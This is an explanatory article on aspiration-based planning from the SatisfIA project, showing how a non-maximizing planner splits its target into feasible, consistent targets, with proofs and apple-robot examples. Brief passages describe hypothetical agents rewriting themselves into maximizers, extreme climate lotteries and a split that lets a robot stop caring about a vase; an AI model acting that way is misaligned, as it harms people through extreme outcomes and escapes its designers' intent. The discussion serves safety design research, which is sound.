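# How a non-maximizing planner splits its target into consistent targets for actions and outcomes

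## What is an aspiration, and why must it be split?

In artificial intelligence and operations research, planning means choosing actions using a model of what each would lead to. Most planners try to make some number as large as possible, such as profit or points in a game. An aspiration is instead a value that the average result should equal, or a set of values in which it should lie. A planner with the aspiration "ten apples" fails if it brings home five on average, and also if it brings home twenty. SatisfIA, a research project at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, works on agents of this type. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the approach its fullest mathematical form.

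A planner acts in many steps, and chance affects what happens between them. A single target for the whole task doesn't specify what the planner should aim for at the second step after good or bad luck at the first.

### The setting

In an example from the SatisfIA team, a household robot has to fetch apples. It can walk to the market, which always works, take the bus, or stay at home. The bus reaches the market in time with probability 2/3 and otherwise brings the robot home with nothing. At the market, the robot buys one or two packs of three apples each, and the day ends.

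The standard model for such a problem is a finite Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states (home in the morning, the market, home in the evening), a finite set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. Some states are terminal, and the episode ends there. Dima and colleagues also require that the process have no cycles, so the planner never returns to a state it has left. Including the time in the state description guarantees this.

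Such models normally include a reward, but this planner instead tracks d evaluation metrics, where d is at least 1. An evaluation metric is a measured quantity, such as the number of apples in stock or a client's body mass, and the model doesn't assume that more of it is better. The Delta, f(s, a, s′), is a list of d numbers giving the change in each metric at one step. The Total is the sum of the Deltas over the episode. The bus ride has a Delta of 0, and buying one pack has a Delta of 3.

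A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probabilities with which the planner takes each action. For any policy π, two functions record what to expect from here on. V(s) is the expected Total still to come from state s, and Q(s, a) is the same quantity after the planner has settled on action a in s. The Bellman equations, the standard recursion in this field, tie them together:

V(s) = sum over all a of π(a | s) · Q(s, a)

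Q(s, a) = sum over all s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · [f(s, a, s′) + V(s′)]

The expectation at a state, V, is the average of Q over the actions that the policy may take there. The expectation after an action, Q, is the average over the possible next states of the Delta plus the next state's V. V is zero at terminal states, so we can compute backwards from the end. Suppose the robot takes the bus and, if it arrives, flips a coin to choose between one pack and two. Then V(market) = ½ · 3 + ½ · 6 = 4.5, and Q(home, bus) = 2/3 · 4.5 + 1/3 · 0 = 3.

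The feasible set of a state contains every expected future Total that some policy can reach from there. It runs from 3 to 6 at the market and from 0 to 6 at home in the morning.

Policies may also have memory, meaning that the action can depend on a stored note as well as on the state. V and Q then depend on the note too. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give a small example in which a planner needs memory. Two starting states lead to the same third state, where one action earns a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. Total cost after the start is limited to 0 for one starting state and 1 for the other, so only a policy whose action depends on the starting state can collect the reward without exceeding a limit. Their planner and that of Dima and colleagues both store only the current target, which stays the same size however long the history grows. In Dima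 and colleagues' problem, for any policy with memory, some memoryless policy has the same expected Total, but storing a target means the planner doesn't have to search for that policy.

With several metrics, targets become sets of points, and four notions from geometry recur:

- A set is *convex* if it contains, along with any two of its points, the whole straight line between them. The interval from 2 to 4 is convex; the set that holds only the numbers 2 and 4 is not, because 3 is missing.
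- The *convex hull* of some points is the smallest convex set around them, which consists of all their weighted averages. The hull of (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) is a triangle, and (1, 1) belongs to it because it equals ½ · (0, 0) + ¼ · (4, 0) + ¼ · (0, 4).
- A *simplex* is the hull of d+1 points in d dimensions that do not all lie in one lower-dimensional slice: a segment, a triangle, a tetrahedron. Each of its points has only one set of weights, as (1, 1) has ½, ¼ and ¼ above. A square lacks this property, since its centre is the midpoint of both diagonals.
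- The *weighted sum* of two sets collects the results of taking one point from each, in every combination, and adding them with the given weights. So ½ · [0, 2] + ½ · [4, 8] = [2, 5]. A convex set averaged with itself gives itself back, whereas ½ · {0, 2} + ½ · {0, 2} = {0, 1, 2}.

### What aspirations can encode

The simplest aspiration is a single number. A household that eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep 5 in reserve can set the target for each weekly shopping trip at 21 + (5 − x), where x is the current stock. With 3 apples left, the target is 23. Deviations on single trips roughly cancel over the weeks, so a target for the expected Total is enough. A less particular household can instead aim for the interval from 21 to 25.

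With several metrics, an aspiration becomes a region. Dima and colleagues consider the task of buying ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples, for at most one euro each. In terms of oranges o, apples a and cost c, the aspiration is the set of all (o, a, c) with o and a at least 0, o + a = 10 and c ≤ 10. The set includes an expected 4 oranges, 6 apples and 9 euros, but not 10 oranges for 11 euros. The planner needs no exchange rate between the metrics because the set already contains every combination the user accepts. The SatisfIA project also gives the example of a climate-managing system that should keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP.

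An aspiration can also bound probabilities. If a metric has a Delta of 1 when the episode ends in some event and 0 otherwise, its expected Total is the probability of that event. A user who wants a parcel delivered with probability at least 0.95 and a vase broken with probability at most 0.01 can set the aspiration [0.95, 1] × [0, 0.01]. The events may overlap or depend on each other, as long as some policy can meet all the bounds together.

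The choice of metric matters because an aspiration constrains only averages. *SatisfIA*, a call for collaborators at the 2024 AI Safety Camp, gives the example of a butler that should make 100–150 ml of tea at 70–80 °C, within ten minutes and for at most a dollar, with at least 95 per cent probability of success. An expected temperature of 75 °C would not ensure this, because tea at 50 °C one day and 100 °C the next has that average. A metric that equals 1 when the tea meets all the requirements, with an aspiration of [0.95, 1], comes much closer to what the user meant.

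### Why not maximize?

The objective a designer writes down seldom captures everything the designer cares about, and the mismatch does the most harm when a capable agent pushes that objective to its extreme. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a version of this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their setting, the designer has a true reward function over outcomes but can give the agent only an approximation. The agent knows the environment and picks the policy that scores highest on the approximation. Under their conditions, this agent does worse than a policy chosen in complete ignorance, like that of a humanoid robot with an untrained network, which falls over and stays down. The exception is when the approximation carries an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. They propose limiting the agent's capability, and prove that the right limit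 yields valuable outcomes. The theorem is about maximizers of a fixed objective, so it supports the motive for aspirations but does not show that a planner with a moderate target is safe.

The SatisfIA project appeals to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An aspiration also makes a measure a target, and it doesn't fix a badly chosen metric. But there are usually few ways to reach the highest value and many ways to reach a moderate one, so a planner aiming for a moderate value can use other criteria to choose how to reach it.

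Economists call stopping short of the maximum "satisficing". In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon described a house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. He called this boundary an "aspiration level", a term he took from psychology. The seller is still free to take $25,000. Simon was thinking of people who cannot do the computations that maximizing requires.

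That freedom causes trouble when the satisficer is a machine. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argued that an agent able to modify itself can easily reach its threshold by becoming a maximizer, since a maximizer's expected score is at least as high as a satisficer's. A reader of the post gave the example of an agent that wants an expected 9 paperclips and enters a game show. If it loses a coin toss, it gets 8. If it wins, it may take 9, or decline and get 10. As a satisficer it would take the 9, so its expectation before the toss is 8.5, below the threshold. As a maximizer it would hold out for 10, which raises its expectation to exactly 9, so it rewrites itself as a maximizer. Other readers objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change, and that an agent whose utility stops rising at the threshold is indifferent to changing.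 One reader also described an agent that has a reason not to change. Its utility is 1 while the expected number of paperclips lies between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise, so it would overshoot its goal if it became a paperclip maximizer. Armstrong answered that agents of this kind already maximize a bounded utility function, and that the remaining dispute was about words.

*Aspiration-based Q-learning* (2023) also adds an upper limit to the goal by replacing "at least" with "equal". A satisficer should harvest at least a given number of apples, while the new agent should harvest that number in expectation. An agent that becomes a maximizer therefore misses the goal, unless the target is the maximum. Satisficing is the special case in which the goal is an interval whose upper end is the highest reachable expected Total.

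The project began with that work, which Clément Dumas did during a bachelor's internship at the Potsdam Institute, supervised by the mathematician Jobst Heitzig (*Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). The agents had to learn from experience how much each action would bring, and they did poorly outside simple environments. Many of the difficulties came from the learning algorithms and had little to do with the aspiration-based policies that Dumas and Heitzig wanted to study. Heitzig therefore switched to planning with a known model, where a computer can calculate V and Q exactly, so any remaining fault must lie in the decision rule. Discussions with other safety researchers about designs with provable properties also encouraged this change. Volunteers joined through the AI Safety Camp and similar programmes. The 2024 paper came out of this planning phase, and a corrected version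 followed in February 2025.

### A solution that works and is useless

With a known model and one metric, meeting a target in expectation turns out to be trivial. Let v_min and v_max be the smallest and largest expected Totals that any policy can reach from the start, and let e be the target. If e lies outside the interval from v_min to v_max, no policy can meet it. If e lies inside, the planner computes

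p = (e − v_min) / (v_max − v_min)

and draws lots once, at the beginning. With probability p it follows the maximizing policy for the whole episode, and with probability 1 − p the minimizing one. The expected Total is p · v_max + (1 − p) · v_min = v_min + p · (v_max − v_min) = e, as required. (If v_min and v_max coincide, every policy yields e.) So a target is feasible exactly when it lies in the interval, and for an aspiration interval the planner can pick any feasible value inside it.

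For the apple robot with a target of 3, p is ½. It walks to the market and buys six apples on half of the days and stays at home on the other half. This gives the right average of three apples a day, but the robot could simply have bought one pack at the market every day.

With apples this is only silly, but the SatisfIA team warns of an agent tasked with restoring the Earth's climate to its pre-industrial state, as measured by global mean temperature. The lottery would choose between causing an ice age and setting off a runaway greenhouse effect, with odds set so that the expected temperature is exactly pre-industrial. Either outcome would be a catastrophe. An aspiration alone therefore does not stop a planner from maximizing some of the time.

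The planner could instead choose at random at every step, taking the action that leads towards the highest Total with a fixed probability and otherwise the one that leads towards the lowest. Some fixed probability must give the right expected Total, since the expected Total varies continuously between its extremes as the probability goes from 0 to 1, but there is no obvious way to compute that probability. The Total might come out moderate over a long episode, but every action would still be extreme, and the behaviour would probably be more erratic than under a single draw.

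### A fresh target at each step

A better planner would look for moderate actions at each step, but it can't rely on the original target to decide what counts as moderate at every step. Suppose the robot, still with a target of 3, takes the bus, which reaches the market only two times in three. If it keeps aiming for 3 at the market, it buys one pack, and the expected Total is 2. To make up for the days when the bus fails, it has to aim for 4.5 at the market, for instance by flipping a coin between one pack and two. The target of 3 for the bus ride thus becomes a target of 4.5 at the market and 0 back at home, which average to the original target because 2/3 · 4.5 + 1/3 · 0 = 3.

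Dima and colleagues call the conversion of old targets into new ones aspiration propagation. When the planner reaches a state, it holds a state-aspiration, the target for the expected Total still to come. It converts this into an action-aspiration for each action it might take and draws one of those actions at random. It then converts the chosen action's target into a state-aspiration for whichever state follows. At every conversion, the new targets must average to the old one, or their average must lie within it if it is a set. The planner can adjust the weights of the average over actions, because it decides how likely each action is, but the environment sets the weights over next states.

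## When does splitting a target guarantee the original target?

At every conversion, the new targets must meet two conditions. The first is feasibility, which means that some policy starting from the new target's state or action has exactly that expected future Total. If the target is a set, this must hold for every point in it. The second is consistency in expectation, which is the averaging rule just described, applied after adding any Deltas to the new targets. If the first target is feasible and every conversion meets both conditions until the episode ends, the planner's expected Total equals the first target or, if that target is a set, lies in it.

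The robot that takes the bus with a target of 3 meets both conditions because its new targets of 4.5 and 0 are achievable and average to 3.

### The general scheme

Dima and colleagues write the method as two alternating procedures. Let Feas(s) be the feasible set of a state s, and Feas(s, a) the feasible set after the planner chooses action a in s. Targets are sets, and a single value counts as a one-point set.

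In the procedure for states, the planner is in a non-terminal state s and holds a state-aspiration E, a non-empty subset of Feas(s).

1. For every action a, it chooses an action-aspiration E(a) inside Feas(s, a). It also chooses probabilities p(a), such that the sum over all a of p(a) · E(a) is a subset of E.
2. It draws an action a with these probabilities and goes on to the procedure for actions with the target E(a).

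In the procedure for actions, the planner has chosen a but not yet carried it out.

1. For every possible next state s′, it chooses a state-aspiration E(s′) inside Feas(s′), such that the sum over all s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · [f(s, a, s′) + E(s′)] is a subset of E(a).
2. It carries out a and observes which s′ follows. If s′ is terminal, it stops. Otherwise it goes back to the procedure for states with the target E(s′).

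The sums are weighted sums of sets, and adding a Delta to a set shifts the whole set by that amount.

The planner has more freedom in the procedure for states because it sets the action probabilities itself. If it gives walking a target of 6 and staying at home a target of 0, it can reach any average between 0 and 6 by changing how often it walks.

### Why the scheme is correct

The proof works backwards from the end of the episode. Since the process has no cycles, we can put the states in an order in which every action leads to a later state. Suppose first that all targets are single values, written e, e(a) and e(s′). The proof establishes two claims for every state s:

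- If the planner arrives in s with a feasible state-aspiration e, its expected future Total is exactly e.
- If it has chosen a in s and holds a feasible action-aspiration e(a), its expected future Total is exactly e(a).

At a terminal state there is nothing more to come, so 0 is the only feasible target, and the planner meets it. Now take any other state s, and suppose that the first claim holds for every state that can follow it. After action a, the planner expects the Delta plus whatever it will collect from the next state on, and by assumption that second part is e(s′). So

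expected future Total after a = sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · [f(s, a, s′) + e(s′)] = e(a),

where the last step is consistency. That proves the second claim for s. Before the planner has drawn an action,

expected future Total from s = sum over a of p(a) · e(a) = e,

again by consistency, which proves the first claim for s. Repeating this for earlier and earlier states brings us to the start of the episode and the original target.

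When the targets are sets, the claims weaken to "the expected future Total lies somewhere in E" and "somewhere in E(a)". From each next state s′, the planner will collect, on average, some amount v(s′) in E(s′). The average of f(s, a, s′) + v(s′) therefore lies in the weighted sum from the procedure for actions, which is a subset of E(a). The step from actions back to the state works the same way. Nobody needs to know the values v(s′) in advance, because the inclusion covers every combination of points in the sets E(s′).

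The original target isn't guaranteed just because the midpoints of the new sets average to its midpoint. Suppose an action has a Delta of 0, leads to one of two states with equal probability, and has the target [2, 4]. The state-aspirations [1, 3] and [3, 5] work because they average to [2, 4]. The wider sets [0, 4] and [2, 6] have the same midpoints but average to [1, 5]. A planner with these sets could get 0 from one state and 2 from the other, for an expected Total of 1, which is below the target.

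The new sets can be smaller than necessary, and Dima and colleagues note that the scheme stays correct even if they shrink to single points. Larger sets leave the planner more ways to behave later in the episode, but smaller sets make the inclusion easier to satisfy, which gives the planner more choice over its next action.

### Why a valid split always exists

The scheme would be of little use if the planner could hold a feasible target and find no way to split it. Two equations for the feasible sets rule this out. They have the same form as the Bellman equations, with sets in place of numbers:

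Feas(s, a) = sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · [f(s, a, s′) + Feas(s′)]

Feas(s) = union, over all probabilities p, of the sum over a of p(a) · Feas(s, a)

with Feas(s) = {0} at terminal states. The first equation holds because the planner can decide separately for each next state how to go on from there, so every combination of feasible futures is open to it. (Here it helps that policies may have memory. Two next states can lead to the same later state, and the planner may have to behave differently there depending on the route.) The second holds because at a state the planner is free to choose both the probabilities and the feasible future that follows each action.

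Let e be any point in a feasible state-aspiration E. Since e belongs to Feas(s), it belongs to one of the sums in the union, so there are probabilities p(a) and points e(a) in Feas(s, a) whose average, weighted by p(a), is e. These form a valid split. After an action, the first equation gives points e(s′) in the same way. The new targets are also feasible, so the planner can keep splitting them until the episode ends.

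For the apple robot, the feasible sets in the morning are [3, 6] for walking, 2/3 · [3, 6] + 1/3 · {0} = [2, 4] for the bus, and {0} for staying at home. No single action can meet a target of 1, but the planner can mix actions, so the feasible set of the morning state is the whole interval from 0 to 6. For example, it can meet a target of 1 by taking the bus half the time with a target of 2 and staying at home otherwise.

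The existence argument only requires the left side of each equation to be contained in the right side. A planner can therefore replace the true feasible sets, which get complicated when there are several metrics, with smaller and simpler sets that still have this property, such as reference simplices. It then has to reject some targets that it could have met, but it keeps the guarantee for the rest. If the sets are too large, the planner might accept a target that no policy can reach.

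The guarantee does not make a split sensible. The lottery between maximizing and minimizing is also a correct run of the scheme, with targets of 6 for walking and 0 for staying at home, so any moderation a planner shows must come from how it chooses among the valid splits.

### Subtracting what has already arrived

The robot that took the bus and still aimed for 3 at the market violated only consistency, since both its targets were feasible.

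Feasibility is easier to overlook because there is a natural rule that seems to take care of everything. The planner subtracts each Delta from its target as it arrives. If it wants ten apples and has just received four, it now wants six. Some sequence models that produce behaviour for a requested return update the request in this way. The rule is always consistent, since e(s′) = e(a) − f(s, a, s′) gives

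sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · [f(s, a, s′) + e(a) − f(s, a, s′)] = e(a).

It even aims for more than the scheme does, namely for the same Total in every episode. Dumas (2023), in *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, gives an example in which it fails. The target is 10, and the first move leads with equal probability to one of two states:

- In one state the planner has already received 15. Its new target is 10 − 15 = −5, but it has no way to give anything back, and the episode ends with a Total of 15.
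- In the other state it has received 1, and its new target is 9. An action there pays exactly 9, the planner takes it, and the Total is 10.

The average is ½ · 15 + ½ · 10 = 12.5, above the target of 10. The split was consistent, because ½ · (15 − 5) + ½ · (1 + 9) = 10, and the planner acted correctly in the second state. The average missed the target because the plan included a −5 in the first state that never occurred.

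To repair the split, the planner has to give the lucky state the only target it can meet there, which is 0, and let the other state make up for the excess. Consistency then requires

½ · (15 + 0) + ½ · (1 + x) = 10,

so x = 4. The planner should aim for 4 where the subtraction rule made it aim for 9. Is 4 within reach? Let m be the smallest expected reward available in that state. If m is at most 4, the planner can mix the action that pays 9 with the one that pays m. If m is larger than 4, then even the smallest expected Total after the first move, ½ · 15 + ½ · (1 + m), is above 10, and no rule could have met the target. So the repair works whenever the first move is compatible with a target of 10 at all.

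For example, if the alternative action gives a reward of 0, the planner takes the 9 with probability 4/9. Its Total is then 15 in half of all episodes, 10 in 2/9 of them and 1 in the remaining 5/18, so the average is 10. The subtraction rule produced a Total of 10 more often, in half of all episodes, but its average was wrong.

An infeasible target can also make a planner maximize, which the approach is meant to avoid. Under the action rule that Dumas wrote for learning agents, an agent takes the action with the lowest expected return if its target is below everything it can expect, and the action with the highest if its target is above everything it can expect. An unlucky agent whose subtractions leave it with a target too high to reach therefore becomes a maximizer.

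### A sum with a constant expected value

For single-value targets, both conditions are easier to understand using one quantity, M, which is the Total received so far plus the planner's current target. At the start nothing has been received, so M equals the original target e.

M can change in two ways. When the planner draws an action, it receives no Delta, and its target changes from the state-aspiration to one of the action-aspirations, which average to the state-aspiration. When the environment moves to the next state, the planner receives f(s, a, s′) and its target changes from e(a) to e(s′), where f(s, a, s′) + e(s′) averages to e(a). In both cases, whatever has happened so far in the episode, the expected value of M after the change equals its value before. M is therefore a martingale, and its average over all possible episodes is e at every step.

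At the end of the episode, the only feasible target is 0, so M equals the Total. The expected Total is therefore e, which proves the result for single values a second time. In this proof, consistency keeps the average of M fixed, and feasibility makes M equal the Total at the end. In Dumas's example, the subtraction rule keeps M at exactly 10 in both states, but in the lucky state the episode ends with an infeasible target of −5, so M is 10 while the Total is 15.

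If both conditions hold, M is also the expected Total for the current episode, given what has happened so far. For example, suppose the robot takes the bus with M = 3. If the bus arrives, M becomes 4.5, and after the coin flip at the market it becomes 3 or 6. If the bus fails, M drops to 0 and stays there. The robot brings home 0, 3 or 6 apples, each with probability 1/3. If it had walked and bought one pack instead, M would have stayed at 3 all day. Both options meet the target of 3 equally well.

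So the guarantee concerns the average over many episodes. If the episodes are independent, the robot's average will settle near 3 apples a day. Any one episode may end far from the target, and the planner's expectation for that episode changes with luck during the episode. After a windfall, the planner doesn't have to return to e. The targets can also move a good deal, even when the planner is never more than one step from the last target.

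With one metric, the variance of the Total equals the sum of the expected squared jumps in M, because jumps at different steps are uncorrelated. For the bus trip, the uncertainty over the bus contributes 2/3 · 1.5² + 1/3 · 3² = 4.5 and the coin flip contributes 2/3 · 1.5² = 1.5, for a total variance of 6. At the market, a target of 4.5 requires some mixture of 3 and 6, so the planner can avoid the coin flip's variance only by choosing another split or another action earlier.

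The same reasoning applies when targets are sets instead of single numbers. The planner adds the Total received so far to its current target set. The probability-weighted average of these shifted sets over all histories always stays inside the original aspiration, so the expected Total ends up there too. Later choices decide where in the aspiration it falls.

A consistent split can preserve an overall limit on a probability while removing the limit in some outcomes. Suppose the aspiration allows a robot to break a vase with probability at most 0.01, and its next action leads to a certain room with probability 0.01. Then assigning [0, 1] to that room and {0} to every other outcome is a consistent split, provided the robot can be sure of sparing the vase everywhere else. The overall limit of 1% still holds, but once the robot is in that room, its target no longer gives it any reason to be careful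 with the vase.

### Which assumptions matter

The starting target must be feasible because no planner can meet a target outside the feasible set. If an aspiration set is only partly feasible, the planner can remove the infeasible part and start with the rest.

The guarantee also depends on a correct model, which includes knowing which state the planner is in. Suppose the bus arrives half the time, but the robot believes the probability is 2/3. It still aims for 4.5 at the market, so its expected Total is ½ · 4.5 = 2.25 instead of 3. In general, the expected Total is off by the sum of the errors at each step, where the error at a step is the true average of f(s, a, s′) + e(s′) minus the average the planner computed. Running more episodes doesn't help, since the same error recurs in each. Errors at different steps may cancel, but the scheme doesn't ensure that they do.

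The ban on cycles is mostly a convenience. It puts the states in an order, so a computer can work out the feasible sets in one backward pass and the proof can use the same order. If a process has cycles but a fixed deadline, including the time in the state removes them. Assuming finitely many states and actions is also a convenience, since it keeps every sum finite.

The guarantee depends on the finite horizon, though a weaker condition can replace it. Suppose a robot with a target of 1 is beside a single apple. At each step it can pick up the apple, which ends the episode, or wait, which changes nothing. Waiting with a target of 1 is feasible, because the robot can still pick up the apple later, and it is consistent, because the Delta is 0 and the target stays the same. So the robot can wait forever while meeting both conditions at every step, and M stays at 1 even though the robot never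 gets the apple. With a deadline, the feasible set for waiting at the last step is {0}, so the robot has to pick up the apple by then.

The proof requires the unfulfilled part of the target to shrink to zero on average over time. A deadline ensures this, as does a fixed minimum chance that the episode ends within, say, every hundred steps, whatever the planner does. Discounting, which Dumas's definition of the return allows, has the same effect. If an apple tomorrow counts only 0.9 times as much as an apple today, a robot that waits with a target of 1 would need a target of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, tomorrow. It can get at most one apple then, so waiting is infeasible and the robot picks up the apple at once.

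## How is a target split when only one quantity is measured?

The general scheme allows every valid split but includes no method for finding one. With a single metric, finding one is easy because every feasible set is an interval, and the planner needs only its two endpoints. The SatisfIA project's basic algorithm, described in *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, builds each split from these endpoints.

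### The algorithm

Before the episode starts, the planner works backwards through the model twice. One pass gives the highest expected Total that any policy can reach:

V_max(s) = the largest Q_max(s, a) over all actions a

Q_max(s, a) = sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · [f(s, a, s′) + V_max(s′)]

The other pass computes V_min and Q_min the same way, using the smallest value instead of the largest. Both V_max and V_min are zero at terminal states. The feasible set is then the interval from V_min(s) to V_max(s) for a state, and from Q_min(s, a) to Q_max(s, a) for an action.

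During the episode, the planner is in some state s with a feasible target e and does the following:

1. For every action a, it sets the action's target e(a) to the point of the action's interval that is closest to e. If the interval contains e, the target stays the same. If not, the target becomes the nearer end of the interval. This is called clipping.
2. It picks an under-achieving action a₋, with e(a₋) ≤ e, and an over-achieving action a₊, with e(a₊) ≥ e.
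3. It computes p = (e − e(a₋)) / (e(a₊) − e(a₋)). If both targets equal e, any p will do, and the project uses ½.
4. It takes a₊ with probability p and a₋ otherwise.
5. It computes how far up the chosen action's interval the target lies, λ = (e(a) − Q_min(s, a)) / (Q_max(s, a) − Q_min(s, a)). (If the interval is a single point, λ is again ½.) When it sees the next state s′, it takes the same relative position there: e(s′) = V_min(s′) + λ · (V_max(s′) − V_min(s′)).

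Step 2 always succeeds because some action has an interval that starts at V_min(s). Since V_min(s) is at most e, clipping cannot raise that action's target above e. Similarly, the action whose interval ends at V_max(s) can always serve as the over-achiever. The planner may use any rule to choose among the candidates, including a random one or one based on safety criteria. The project requires only that the rule evaluate each action separately, since comparing all pairs would take too long when there are many actions. By contrast, when no action matched the target, the learning agents in *Aspiration-based Q-learning* always mixed the two actions whose values were closest to it on either side.

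The targets are feasible by construction, so only consistency needs checking. Step 3 makes the two action targets average to e. For step 5, we insert the new targets into the average over next states:

sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · [f(s, a, s′) + V_min(s′) + λ · (V_max(s′) − V_min(s′))]

= (1 − λ) · Q_min(s, a) + λ · Q_max(s, a) = e(a).

This works because λ is the same for every next state, so the sum splits into the two Bellman equations. The general proof then guarantees that the original target is met.

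The Delta enters step 5 only through the intervals, because Q_min and Q_max include it and V_min and V_max no longer do. If the action has only one possible outcome, step 5 amounts to subtracting the Delta from the target, but the two differ when chance is involved. In Dumas's example, where subtraction missed the target, suppose the unlucky state offers a choice between 9 and 0. The first move then has the interval from 8 to 12.5, and a target of 10 lies 4/9 of the way up. The lucky state, where nothing more can happen, gets a target of 0, and the unlucky state gets 4/9 · 9 = 4, as the consistency equation required.

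### Shopping for 2.5 apples

Suppose the apple robot is at home in the morning with a target of 2.5. The market's interval runs from 3 to 6, as before, and clipping gives these targets for the morning:

| Action | Interval | Target | Possible role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 | over-achieving |
| Take the bus | 2 to 4 | 2.5 | either |
| Stay at home | 0 only | 0 | under-achieving |

Say the robot picks staying at home and walking. Then it walks with probability p = (2.5 − 0) / (3 − 0) = 5/6. Walking has a target of 3, at the bottom of its interval, so λ = 0 and the target at the market is also 3. The robot buys one pack there. It ends up with 0 apples with probability 1/6 and 3 apples with probability 5/6. The average is 2.5 and the variance is 5/6 · 9 − 2.5² = 1.25.

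Now suppose the robot picks the pair of staying at home and taking the bus. The bus has a target of 2.5, so p = 1 and the robot takes the bus for certain. This target is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if the bus arrives, the new target is 3 + ¼ · 3 = 3.75, and the robot buys two packs with probability ¼ and one pack otherwise. If the bus fails, the target is 0. The robot gets 0 apples with probability 1/3, 3 apples with probability 2/3 · 3/4 = 1/2, and 6 apples with probability 2/3 · 1/4 = 1/6. The average is again 2.5, but the variance is 4.25.

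There are four possible pairs, since the bus can fill either role. In the three pairs that include the bus, the robot takes the bus for certain, because the bus alone can meet the whole target. So the algorithm produces one of two distributions, depending only on which pair the robot picks.

The lottery between walking and staying at home has the lowest variance of any mixture of 0, 3 and 6 apples that averages 2.5. With this lottery, the robot stays at home one day in six. The bus plan involves no lottery in the morning, but the uncertainty over the bus adds 3.125 to the variance and the draw at the market adds 1.125.

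The intervals for walking and taking the bus both contain the target of 3.5. If the robot picks these two options, it chooses between them with equal probability. At the market, its target is 3.5 if it walked and 5.25 if it took the bus.

### Why clip the target?

The planner uses the target's relative position when it moves from an action to the next state. It could do the same when it moves from a state to an action, so that a target halfway up the state's interval would become a target halfway up each action's interval. This split is also valid, and it has the advantage that a target inside an interval never ends up at an endpoint.

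Rescaling adds unnecessary randomness. In an example from the SatisfIA project, an agent can buy zero apples or one apple on each of two days, and its target is 1. On the first day, the state's interval runs from 0 to 2. The interval is 0 to 1 for buying nothing and 1 to 2 for buying one apple. Rescaling gives these actions targets of 0.5 and 1.5, so the agent has to toss a coin to choose between them. On the second day, its target is 0.5 in either case, so it tosses another coin. It ends up with 0, 1 or 2 apples, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼.

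With clipping, both actions have a target of 1 on the first day, since both intervals contain 1. The agent's target for the second day is 0 if it buys an apple on the first day and 1 if it doesn't, so it ends up with one apple either way.

The difference grows with the length of the task. Over 100 days with a target of 50, an agent that rescales has a 50 per cent chance of buying an apple each day, so it ends up with exactly 50 only about 8 per cent of the time. An agent that clips always gets 50, and on most days it can still choose whether to buy. It loses this choice only when it already has 50 apples or needs to buy one on every remaining day to reach 50.

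*Aspiration-based Q-learning* describes a similar problem in a simpler design, where the agent aims at every step for the same fraction λ of the way from the lowest action value to the highest. In one two-step example, the agent could have guaranteed a return of 2 by aiming for the top of the range and then the bottom, but the fixed fraction made it toss a coin both times. A user also can't tell from λ alone what return to expect. In another example the expected return was 20λ², so a λ of ½ produced 5 out of a possible 20. The planning algorithm avoids both problems by recomputing λ after every action.

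However, clipping only reduces the randomness of the next draw. It doesn't account for what happens after the action, so in the apple example the bus still has the higher variance even though it needs no draw in the morning.

### What happens at the end of an interval

Clipping can make the planner minimize or maximize the metric for the rest of the episode. Suppose it takes an over-achieving action whose interval lies entirely above the target. Clipping sets the action's target to Q_min(s, a), the lowest value the action can have, so λ = 0 and the next state's target is V_min(s′). In that state, an action can be the under-achiever only if its own lowest value equals V_min(s′). Step 3 then gives all the probability to such actions, and the one the planner takes again has its lowest value as its target. The same happens in every later state, so the planner keeps minimizing. By the same argument,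 taking an under-achieving action whose interval lies entirely below the target makes the planner maximize the metric from then on.

For the apple robot, minimizing after the walk means buying one pack. In an environment where an agent can do more, it could be as drastic as the lottery between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, except that the planner first takes one action of its own choosing. This only happens when neither action of the pair can meet the target by itself. Early in a long episode, many actions usually can. Near the end, the intervals are narrow, and there may be no such action left.

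The project suggests replacing the maximizing and minimizing policies with two more moderate ones and using their expected Totals as the ends of the intervals. The algorithm and its proof stay the same, as long as the upper policy's expected Total is at least the lower policy's in every state. The planner then has to reject targets outside the narrower range, but its own targets always stay between the moderate policies' expected Totals.

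Staying away from the ends of the intervals can make the Total less predictable. For example, suppose the lower policy stays at home in the morning but, if it ever finds itself at the market, buys two packs with probability ¼ and one pack otherwise. The market's interval then starts at 3.75 instead of 3. If the robot mixes staying at home with walking, its target for walking is 3.75, and it walks with probability 2.5 / 3.75 = 2/3. At the market it buys one or two packs, so it no longer minimizes. It ends up with 0, 3 or 6 apples with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, as if it had taken the bus, and the variance rises from 1.25 to 4.25.

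### From a number to an interval

A user seldom needs an exact average, and an exact target leaves fewer policies to choose from than a range does. A memoryless policy for the apple robot consists of three probabilities: those of walking, of taking the bus, and of buying two packs at the market. The policies with an expected Total of exactly 2.5 form a surface with no volume in this three-dimensional space, while those with an expected Total between 2 and 3 fill a solid region.

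The SatisfIA project therefore extended the algorithm to intervals. Suppose the planner is in state s and has a target interval E of width w inside the state's feasible interval. The midpoint of an interval I is written m(I).

1. For every action a, it chooses E(a) as the interval closest to E that lies inside the action's feasible interval. E(a) has width w, unless the feasible interval is narrower than that, in which case E(a) is the whole feasible interval.
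2. It picks actions a₋ and a₊ with m(E(a₋)) ≤ m(E) ≤ m(E(a₊)).
3. It takes a₊ with probability p = (m(E) − m(E(a₋))) / (m(E(a₊)) − m(E(a₋))), and a₋ otherwise.
4. It carries each end of E(a) into the next state's interval separately, by its relative position, as the basic algorithm does with a single number.

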